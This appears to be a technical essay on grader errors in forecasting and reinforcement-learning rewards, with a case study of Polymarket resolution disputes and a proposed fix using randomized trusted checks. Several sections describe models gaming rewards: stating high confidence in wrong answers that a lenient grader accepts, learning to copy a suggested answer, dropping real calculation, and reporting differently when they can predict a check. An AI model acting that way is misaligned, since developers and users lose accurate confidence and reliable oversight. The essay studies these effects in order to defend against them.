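A low overall error rate can hide large errors on questions about obscure events. Suppose a tenth of all questions concern obscure events, 30% of those events happen, and the grading agents wrongly mark half of the ones that happen as not having happened. This adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, but a forecaster who gives an obscure event a 60% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 30%. Sending only disputed questions to a stronger agent doesn't fix this, because agents that search the same sources can all miss the same event and so agree on the wrong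 answer.

### Being right and being marked right

Training with any of these graders moves a model's stated confidence towards the probability that the grader will accept its answer. When the grader's errors are systematic, a user can't use a single pair of error rates to convert that confidence into the probability that the answer is correct, because answers with the same stated confidence can have different probabilities of being correct.

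Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader without an answer key that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If a model can tell the two groups apart and is certain of its answers, it gets the best expected score by reporting 0.51 on the hard problems and 0.99 on the easy ones. But it might also report 0.51 on an easy problem because it is unsure of its answer. A user who sees only the number can't tell these cases apart, and would discard correct answers to the hardest problems, where help is most valuable. If the model can't tell hard problems from easy ones, it learns to report something closer to an average. That average is too low for the hard problems it solves, solely because the grader rejects so many correct answers to them.

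A reward for correct answers can also change which answer the model gives. Suppose a model thinks the answer to a question is 60% likely to be a certain formula and 40% likely to be a certain number. The grader that accepts 60% of correct formulas, 98% of correct numbers and no wrong answers would accept the formula with probability 0.36 and the number with probability 0.39. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, the model does best to give the number with a confidence of 0.39, even though it thinks the formula is more likely to be correct.

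## When the forecaster can influence the grader

In the formula example, the model chose the less likely of two honest answers because the grader was better at recognising it. A model may also find indefensible answers that the grader nearly always accepts.

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. Its honest answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and the grader judges it without error. The other answer is certainly wrong, but the grader accepts it 95% of the time. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, an answer that the grader accepts with probability q earns q² on average if the model states q as its confidence.

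| Answer | Chance correct | Chance accepted | Best confidence | Expected reward | Expected reward with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wrong but accepted | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.90 |

The wrong answer earns nearly twice as much. Its stated confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated to the verdict, because the grader accepts 95% of such answers, but none of them is correct. The Brier term doesn't prevent this because it uses the same verdict. It doesn't cause the problem either, since a reward based only on the verdict would also favour the wrong answer, by 0.95 to 0.70.

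When a model gave deliberately wrong answers under the Brier term alone, it needed no grader error, and users could tell from its confidence of 0 not to rely on those answers. Here, the model states high confidence in its wrong answers, which gives users a reason to rely on them. If the exploit works on half the questions, the model states 0.95 on that half and is always wrong. On the other half, it states 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. A user who reads only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 therefore sees only wrong answers. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

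Correcting the score for random errors makes the problem worse. With assumed rates of a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, the earlier formula gives (0.95 − 0.05)/0.8 = 1.125, so the best confidence for the wrong answer rises to 1, the maximum. The assumed rates also go out of date as the model learns to use the exploit. If 1% of wrong answers use it at first, it adds about one percentage point to the false acceptance rate, but once every wrong answer uses it, that rate is 95%.

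### What happens in training

Training can reinforce only behavior that a model already shows occasionally. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a false acceptance exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They added one kind of error at a time to an exact checker and used it to train two language models on sums with several decimal numbers. The table shows the share of new sums that the models got right on a single try after training. Feature A and feature B are two properties of an answer's wording. Either one made the checker accept the answer, whether or not its result was correct.

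| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with feature A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
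| Accepts any answer with feature B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejections tied to a format did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the format. False acceptances that a model could bring about did much more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate climbed to almost 100% within about the first 50 of the 500 training steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from and their accuracy stalled.

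Feature A led to a similar plateau, since a model could add it and still do the sum properly. Feature B tended to accompany careless work, so rewarding it trained the models to stop calculating.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with 51 other features, one per run, that had each appeared in 5% to 15% of the original model's answers. The more common features associated with wrong answers caused collapse, while the rarer ones mostly disappeared and did no harm. Features associated with correct answers tended to cause a plateau even if they were rare at first, because learning to do the sums also made the feature more frequent.

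A low initial error rate did not guarantee that a checker was safe to train against. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse.

The checker's errors had little effect when a model didn't produce the outputs that triggered them. One instruction-tuned model never produced feature B during training, and it learned as if the checker were perfect. The two original models also didn't adopt feature B when the checker accepted it only half the time. Honest work eventually earned more reward than feature B would have, but at the start, when the models got about a fifth of the sums right, feature B would have earned more. Knowing which behaviour earns the most reward is therefore not enough to predict which one a model will learn.

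The same split appears with less artificial graders. Gupta and Joshi describe coding tests that passed some wrong programs and so inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps over 800 steps. By contrast, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed when a language model was the judge. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the score from a lenient grader reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training the same model on exact scores raised the true score to 0.87.

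*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong grader on medical questions. Under the weak grader, the model's score on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, even as the scores that grader gave rose. Under the strong grader, the HealthBench score kept improving to 0.316.

A developer who sees only the grader's verdicts can't detect the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the same rise in acceptance can accompany a rise or a fall in correctness, depending on which accepted answers are right.

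Egashira and colleagues tracked true accuracy, rewards and error rates, but not stated confidence, and Gupta and Joshi report no measurements of it in the 58 studies they survey. The prediction that confidence would settle near 0.95 on wrong answers therefore comes from the algebra. It is plausible because models trained with a Brier term move towards the frequencies they are scored on. An experiment could easily check it by having the model state its confidence in each sum.

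### Threats over a missile report

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count under its rules.

In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how strangers then pressed him to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. One man wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000, described Fabian's family, and gave him 90 minutes to change the report. Fabian refused and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and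 said it had banned the accounts involved.

Traders bet most of the money after the missile strike. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), about $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, and traders bet another $7 million while the outcome was in dispute. Fabian puts the total at more than $14 million. The late traders were betting on the verdict, and two of them stood to win about $400,000 each from a "no". Each percentage point increase in the chance of that verdict was therefore worth at least $4,000 to each of them.

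Fabian told the Post that he had briefly thought of giving in because the detail hardly mattered. That made the report a good target, since it was worth millions to the traders but almost nobody else had a reason to check whether it stayed accurate.

Influencing the grader is worth far more in a market than under a scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecaster who gives an event probability p expects to lose p(1 − p), so controlling the verdict is worth at most a quarter of the stake. In a market, once the truth is clear, contracts on the losing side may sell for 2 cents. A trader who buys them and gets the grader to rule for that side collects $1 for each, or 50 times the purchase price.

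### Votes by people with money at stake

Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and that the outcome stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. People challenge about 1.5% of proposals. Token holders who vote against the final result lose part of their stake.

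A voter therefore does best by voting with the expected majority. The truth is usually the obvious choice, but a large holder can make another answer safer. *SoK* (2025) found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket traded about $7 million of contracts on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that someone proposed "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, others challenged it, and a vote confirmed "yes" anyway. One large holder had cast many of the "yes" votes, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

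Voters often have a direct interest in the result. According to The Defiant, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that a prominent voter admitted to regularly voting on contracts he held. This doesn't prove that voters with an interest voted dishonestly, since some may have bet on the outcome they believed was correct.

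### Defences and their limits

Relying on several sources makes a verdict harder to influence if the sources are independent. Suppose a bettor has a 10% chance of swaying any one reporter. If the verdict follows the majority of three reporters who work separately, the chance of changing it falls to 2.8%. If two of them copy the third, the chance stays at 10%. A news site in India quoted Fabian's report within two days, so counting articles would have overstated the evidence. Panels of language models have the same weakness because the models share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi also found no study that had tested methods for combining correlated judges during training.

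A grader can also work without seeing who gains from the verdict or reading anything meant to persuade it. In the experiments on sums, a checker that saw only the final number could not have rewarded feature A or B. But it would still have accepted the near misses, because that error was in judging the number itself. To grade an essay or a medical consultation, the grader has to read the text, which may mislead it.

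Developers can instead train a judge to reject known exploits. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. However, a new search found other inputs that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Human voters are harder to shield. Their accounts are anonymous, so a platform can't easily verify that a voter has no bet, and voters can read the bettors' arguments online.

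Another approach is to keep the gain from a false verdict below its cost. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, work out the terms for a market in which each contract pays the fraction of arbiters who vote yes. With m arbiters, one who holds n contracts gains n/m dollars by falsely voting yes. Against this, the market pays arbiters for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague, on a scale set by an amount k. Let δ be the difference an arbiter's own finding makes to the chance that a colleague found a yes. A false vote then costs kδ/2 on average, so honesty is best if

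k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

If an arbiter holds 1,000 contracts and δ is 0.8, k must be $250 with ten arbiters and $25 with a hundred. The maximum total payment is $2,500 in both cases, so adding arbiters doesn't reduce the cost of getting them to report honestly.

Trading fees can fund these payments as long as no arbiter holds too much of the market. In the worst case that Freeman and colleagues consider, with a perfectly clear question, their formula gives a fee of about 4.6% if no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money wagered. If the limit is 1%, the fee rises to about 15%. The result assumes that all other arbiters vote honestly. A trader can also evade the limit by opening several accounts.

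For token votes, Liu and colleagues require that the stake needed to control the vote be at least as large as the possible gain. If 65% of the votes decide the outcome, a possible gain of $6.5 million requires $10 million of committed stake. They examined 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets, using the value of open positions at the time of the challenge as the possible gain. In 24 of these markets, the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control UMA's vote. The Fabian case suggests that this measure of the gain can be too low, because most of the money there was bet during the dispute. A platform could prevent such late bets by halting trading as soon as someone challenges an outcome.

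That limit doesn't apply to threats, which take almost no money or effort to send, or to training, where a wrong answer is no harder for a model to produce than a right one. If the wrong answer earns a higher reward in training, shrinking every reward in the same proportion won't change that.

A stake also deters dishonest voting only if voters can lose it. Under UMA's rules, a dishonest majority wins the vote and keeps its tokens, although their price may fall. Liu and colleagues would therefore let anyone post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of those who voted for a false outcome and use it to compensate traders. The verdict would still stand, so that winning traders could be paid at once. In their simulations, when checking an outcome cost a voter $1 on average, rewards of about $120 per market attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that had sufficient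 stake.

The guarantee assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated vote in time and that the reviewer is always right. Manipulators would then have reason to bribe or threaten the reviewer. Appeals also work only if there is a correct answer to enforce. In an $85 million dispute in 2026 over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, some traders argued that the sale date should count, not the disclosure date. The token holders settled on "no", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. A reviewer would have faced the same disagreement about the rules.

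A developer can use a trusted grader at intervals during training. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at one step in ten, models that would otherwise have plateaued kept improving. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by feature B. In most cases the models still produced the feature that fooled the faulty checker, but learned to combine it with correct sums.

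## Combining a cheap grader with random trusted checks

In the experiments on sums, using an exact checker at one training step in ten helped, but the faulty checker still set the reward at the other nine. A few trusted verdicts can help more if the payer uses them to cancel the cheap grader's errors.

The payer scores every forecast against the cheap verdict z, which gives S(r, z). With probability π it also obtains a trusted verdict. Assume for now that this equals the true outcome y. For the forecasts it checks, the payer adds the difference between the two scores, divided by π:

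S(r, z) + [S(r, y) − S(r, z)] / π.

Averaged over the random draw, the forecaster receives

(1 − π) · S(r, z) + π · S(r, z) + [S(r, y) − S(r, z)] = S(r, y).

The cheap grader's score cancels, so the best report is again p. The calculation uses no property of z, so it holds whether the grader's errors are random, systematic or caused by a trick. As with plain weighting, π must be known and never zero, and the forecaster must be unable to predict the draw.

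Suppose the forecaster reports 0.9, the cheap grader marks the answer correct, and the answer is wrong. The Brier score is 0.99 using the cheap grader's verdict and 0.19 using the true one. If the payer checks with probability π = 0.1, the forecaster gets 0.99 without a check and 0.99 − 0.80/0.1 = −7.01 with one. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 7.01 = 0.19, the true score. When the cheap grader and the trusted check agree, a check doesn't change the score.

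In the last section, a wrong answer that the grader marked correct 95% of the time earned 0.90, while an honest attempt earned 0.49. Under the combined score, the wrong answer earns −0.90 on average, as it would with a perfect grader, even if the payer checks only one answer in a hundred.

This protection requires the division by π. If the payer instead uses the trusted verdict for a random tenth of answers and the cheap grader's verdict for the rest, the wrong answer still gets a favourable verdict 85.5% of the time and earns 0.73. The payer would have to check more than 26% of answers for honesty to earn more.

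### Noise, and where to check

The random draw adds a variance of (1/π − 1) · [S(r, y) − S(r, z)]² to the payment. Under the Brier rule, this is zero when the verdicts agree and (1/π − 1)(2r − 1)² when they don't. The added variance therefore depends on how often the graders disagree and how far the report is from 0.5.

The table is for a forecaster that honestly reports 0.9, with one forecast in ten checked.

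| Payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| True score on every forecast | 0.24 |
| Weighted score on checked forecasts only | 2.83 |
| Fixed 1, minus the weighted loss on checked forecasts | 0.81 |
| Combined score, verdicts disagree 1% of the time | 0.34 |
| Combined score, verdicts disagree 5% of the time | 0.59 |
| Combined score, verdicts disagree 20% of the time | 1.10 |

The third row is equivalent to using a cheap grader that gives everyone full marks. A real grader does worse than that here if it disagrees with the trusted one more than about 10% of the time. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy for estimating averages, in which the cheap score is multiplied by a constant λ wherever it appears. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with trusted labels alone.

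The payer can also check more often where the graders are likely to disagree. For a given number of checks, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared correction. Suppose the graders disagree on 1% of 800 numerical answers and 25% of 200 formulas. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9, the square roots are in the ratio 1 to 5. With 100 checks, the payer should check 5.6% of the numbers and 27.8% of the formulas, which roughly halves the added variance compared with checking 10% of each.

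Feng and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested FactForm on 998 new answers. They sent annotators all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges, plus a random sample of 233 of the other 831. They then weighted each label by the inverse of the answer's chance of being selected.

Targeting the checks is risky when the payer is wrong about where the grader errs. If the payer is sure that the grader never errs on numbers and checks only one in a thousand of those grades, any error a check finds is counted a thousand times in the total. A minimum check rate limits how much one error can count.

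### From surveys to machine learning

Survey statisticians had both parts of this method decades ago. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits the weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and the use of predictions alongside it to Cassel and colleagues (1976). For example, a survey office might have a rough income estimate for every household but interview only some of them. It uses the interviews to learn how far off the rough estimates are and adjusts the total accordingly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) connects the same idea to work on missing data by Robins and colleagues (1994).

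Statisticians call such estimators *doubly robust*, because only the assumed check rate or the cheap scores have to be right, not both. If the payer divides by π′ when the true check rate is π, the average payment is S(r, z) + (π/π′) · [S(r, y) − S(r, z)]. This equals the true score if π′ = π, and it is also right on average if the cheap scores are. A payer that randomly selects the checks itself knows π. It should not rely on the cheap scores being right on average, since a forecaster may be able to change how often the cheap grader errs.

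*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applied the approach to machine-learning predictions, correcting a large set of them with a small labelled sample. In every application it reports, confidence intervals computed as if the predictions were correct missed the true answer. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, added targeted labelling and cut the number of labels needed by over 80% in one of their tests. Those savings depend on a good predictor. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that uninformative predictions leave the number of labels needed unchanged.

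### Comparing and auditing stated confidence

In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare the Brier losses of two confidence rules, using the predictions of a cheap *probe*, a model that predicts whether each answer is correct. They then use trusted labels on a separate sample to estimate how far the probe's errors have shifted the difference between the losses, and subtract that shift. A developer choosing between two rules can use this method to avoid the reversals that Feng and colleagues found with exact-match grading.

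In one constructed test, the first rule's loss was 0.0004 higher than the second's. A probe with a constant error estimated it to be 0.0028 lower, so relying on the probe meant choosing the wrong rule. Correction removed this bias, and the estimate then averaged 0.0004, but it did not always make the estimate less variable. Compared with using the trusted labels alone, the standard deviation was 20% lower with an ideal probe, unchanged with an uninformative one, and 30% higher with one whose predictions were reversed.

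Such small differences are also hard to establish. Dey and colleagues never confirmed an improvement in these experiments with the strictest intervals they tried, even using 2,000 labelled prompts and 8,000 unlabelled ones. A less demanding test used only trusted labels and checked only whether a new rule beat the current one. It led to the adoption of a better rule in 43% of 47,400 trials on stored data, compared with 15% for a standard alternative. Adding a probe, even an ideal one, did not reduce the number of labels this test needed.

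Even the better rule can leave predictable errors. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes all come from confusing minutes with hours. The model is perfectly calibrated, and no rule that uses only the 0.8 can separate the bad answers from the good. Their audit uses trusted labels to test whether features of the question or answer predict the gap between confidence and correctness. It treats each prompt as one observation, because several answers to the same prompt often share a mistake. A model that passes the audit may still have large errors, because the audit can detect only errors that correlate with the features it tests.

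A lower Brier loss doesn't necessarily help a user either. In one of their cases, the user accepted only answers with confidence of at least 0.9. Recalibration lowered the model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

### As a training reward

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) used this estimator as a reward to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the cheap grader's reward came from a learned estimate of correctness, and half from whether the model's answer matched the suggestion. The trusted grader was a program that checked the answer exactly. Each row averages three runs.

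| Reward | Answers checked | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | 0% | 31.8% | 40.6% |
| Trusted verdict where checked, cheap reward elsewhere | 5% | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| Trusted verdict where checked, cheap reward elsewhere | 20% | 44.8% | 63.7% |
| Weighted trusted verdict only | 5% | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Combined | 5% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| Combined, with recalibrated cheap reward and targeted checks | 5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
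| Trusted verdict only | 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

With the cheap grader alone, the model learned to copy the classmate. Substituting trusted verdicts without the division barely helped at a 5% check rate, as the algebra suggests. Weighting alone prevented the copying, and adding the cheap grader made learning faster. The table leaves out the 4,096 verified answers Wang used to train the cheap grader. With those included, the best combined version used about as many trusted verdicts as weighting alone at a 20% check rate, and still learned slightly faster (94.9% average accuracy against 93.6%).

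*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a similar improvement on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The faulty grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer with those digits correct. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With a correction computed from trusted labels on a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The paper also proves that no procedure that uses only the faulty verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

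Xia and colleagues apply the idea to training on preferences, where a language model judges which of two responses is better. They biased the judges towards the first response, the longer one or the one most like the judge's own writing, then corrected for these biases with a smaller set of trusted labels. Results came close to those from training only on trusted labels. In two of the three tasks, though, the trusted "human" labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

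The algebra implies that the combined score should also work for rewarding a stated confidence, but none of these experiments tried it.

### Rare, large corrections

Training may not preserve an average that depends on rare, large numbers. Suppose a model gives four correct answers at 0.70 confidence and four wrong ones at 0.95 that the cheap grader marks correct, under the reward of Damani and colleagues with 5% of answers checked. That grader's rewards are 0.91 for the correct answers and almost 1 for the wrong ones, and a check changes a wrong answer's reward to −37. On average, the wrong answers' rewards are 0.91 below the group mean, so training should suppress those answers.

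GRPO reverses this by dividing by the standard deviation. In 81% of groups, none of the wrong answers get a trusted check, and the division turns their tiny lead into a full standard deviation above the mean. In most of the other groups, the −37 shrinks to −2.6. Averaged over the random draw, training pushes each wrong answer up by 0.74 standard deviations. This didn't happen in Wang's runs because they used RLOO, which skips the division.

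Even without the division, a correction of −37 can cause a very large update. Capping the multiplier, as Xia and colleagues do in one of their methods, reduces this risk. With a cap of w in place of 1/π, the average score is a weighted average of the trusted score, with weight πw, and the cheap grader's score, with weight 1 − πw. At a 5% check rate, a cap of 10 instead of 20 gives each half the weight. The wrong answer then scores at most 0.23 on average, still less than the 0.49 for answering honestly. But stated confidence settles halfway between the chance that the answer is correct and the chance that the cheap grader accepts it.

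A forecaster that can tell when a check is coming has no incentive to report its true belief. With the belief of 0.9, the grader that would accept such answers 77% of the time, and π = 0.1, the forecaster's best report is 0.77 if it knows that the payer won't check. If it knows that the payer will check, the correction is multiplied by ten and its best report is 1. Reporting its true belief of 0.9 is best only when it can't tell. In training, checked questions must therefore not differ from the rest in format, subject or timing, unless the payer has allowed for the difference in π.

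### When the trusted grader is wrong

The proof shows that the average payment equals the score against the trusted verdict. That verdict may itself be mistaken, and the mistakes can be large for questions of judgment.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better. They let the researchers discuss disagreements and kept only labels given with strong confidence. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that a human would match the labels 77% of the time, while the language model Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time. Agreement on the discarded pairs would presumably have been lower. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, so more careful checks might agree more often, though they would take longer.

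If one such researcher supplied the trusted verdict and erred equally in both directions, a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 would do best to report 0.23 + 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.72. Checking more forecasts would not change this. The payer could correct the trusted verdict for known error rates, but would need an even better grader to measure those rates.

Even questions with a definite answer can be hard to label reliably. In Feng and colleagues' factual questions, the two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers and a third had to decide. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 test items by planting flaws in sound research proposals, so the right answers should have been certain. However, human reviewers of a sample judged only an estimated 86% of the items valid.

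The problem grows as cheap graders improve. If the cheap grader errs on 1% of answers and the trusted one on 3%, independently, the trusted grader is wrong in about three out of four disagreements. Most corrections therefore penalise a forecaster for being right, and dividing by π magnifies each one. A payer would do well to have someone review the trusted verdict before applying a large correction, as long as all disagreements are reviewed and not only those that a forecaster contests.

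Nor do checks help against an answer that fools both graders. The two verdicts agree, so the correction is zero.
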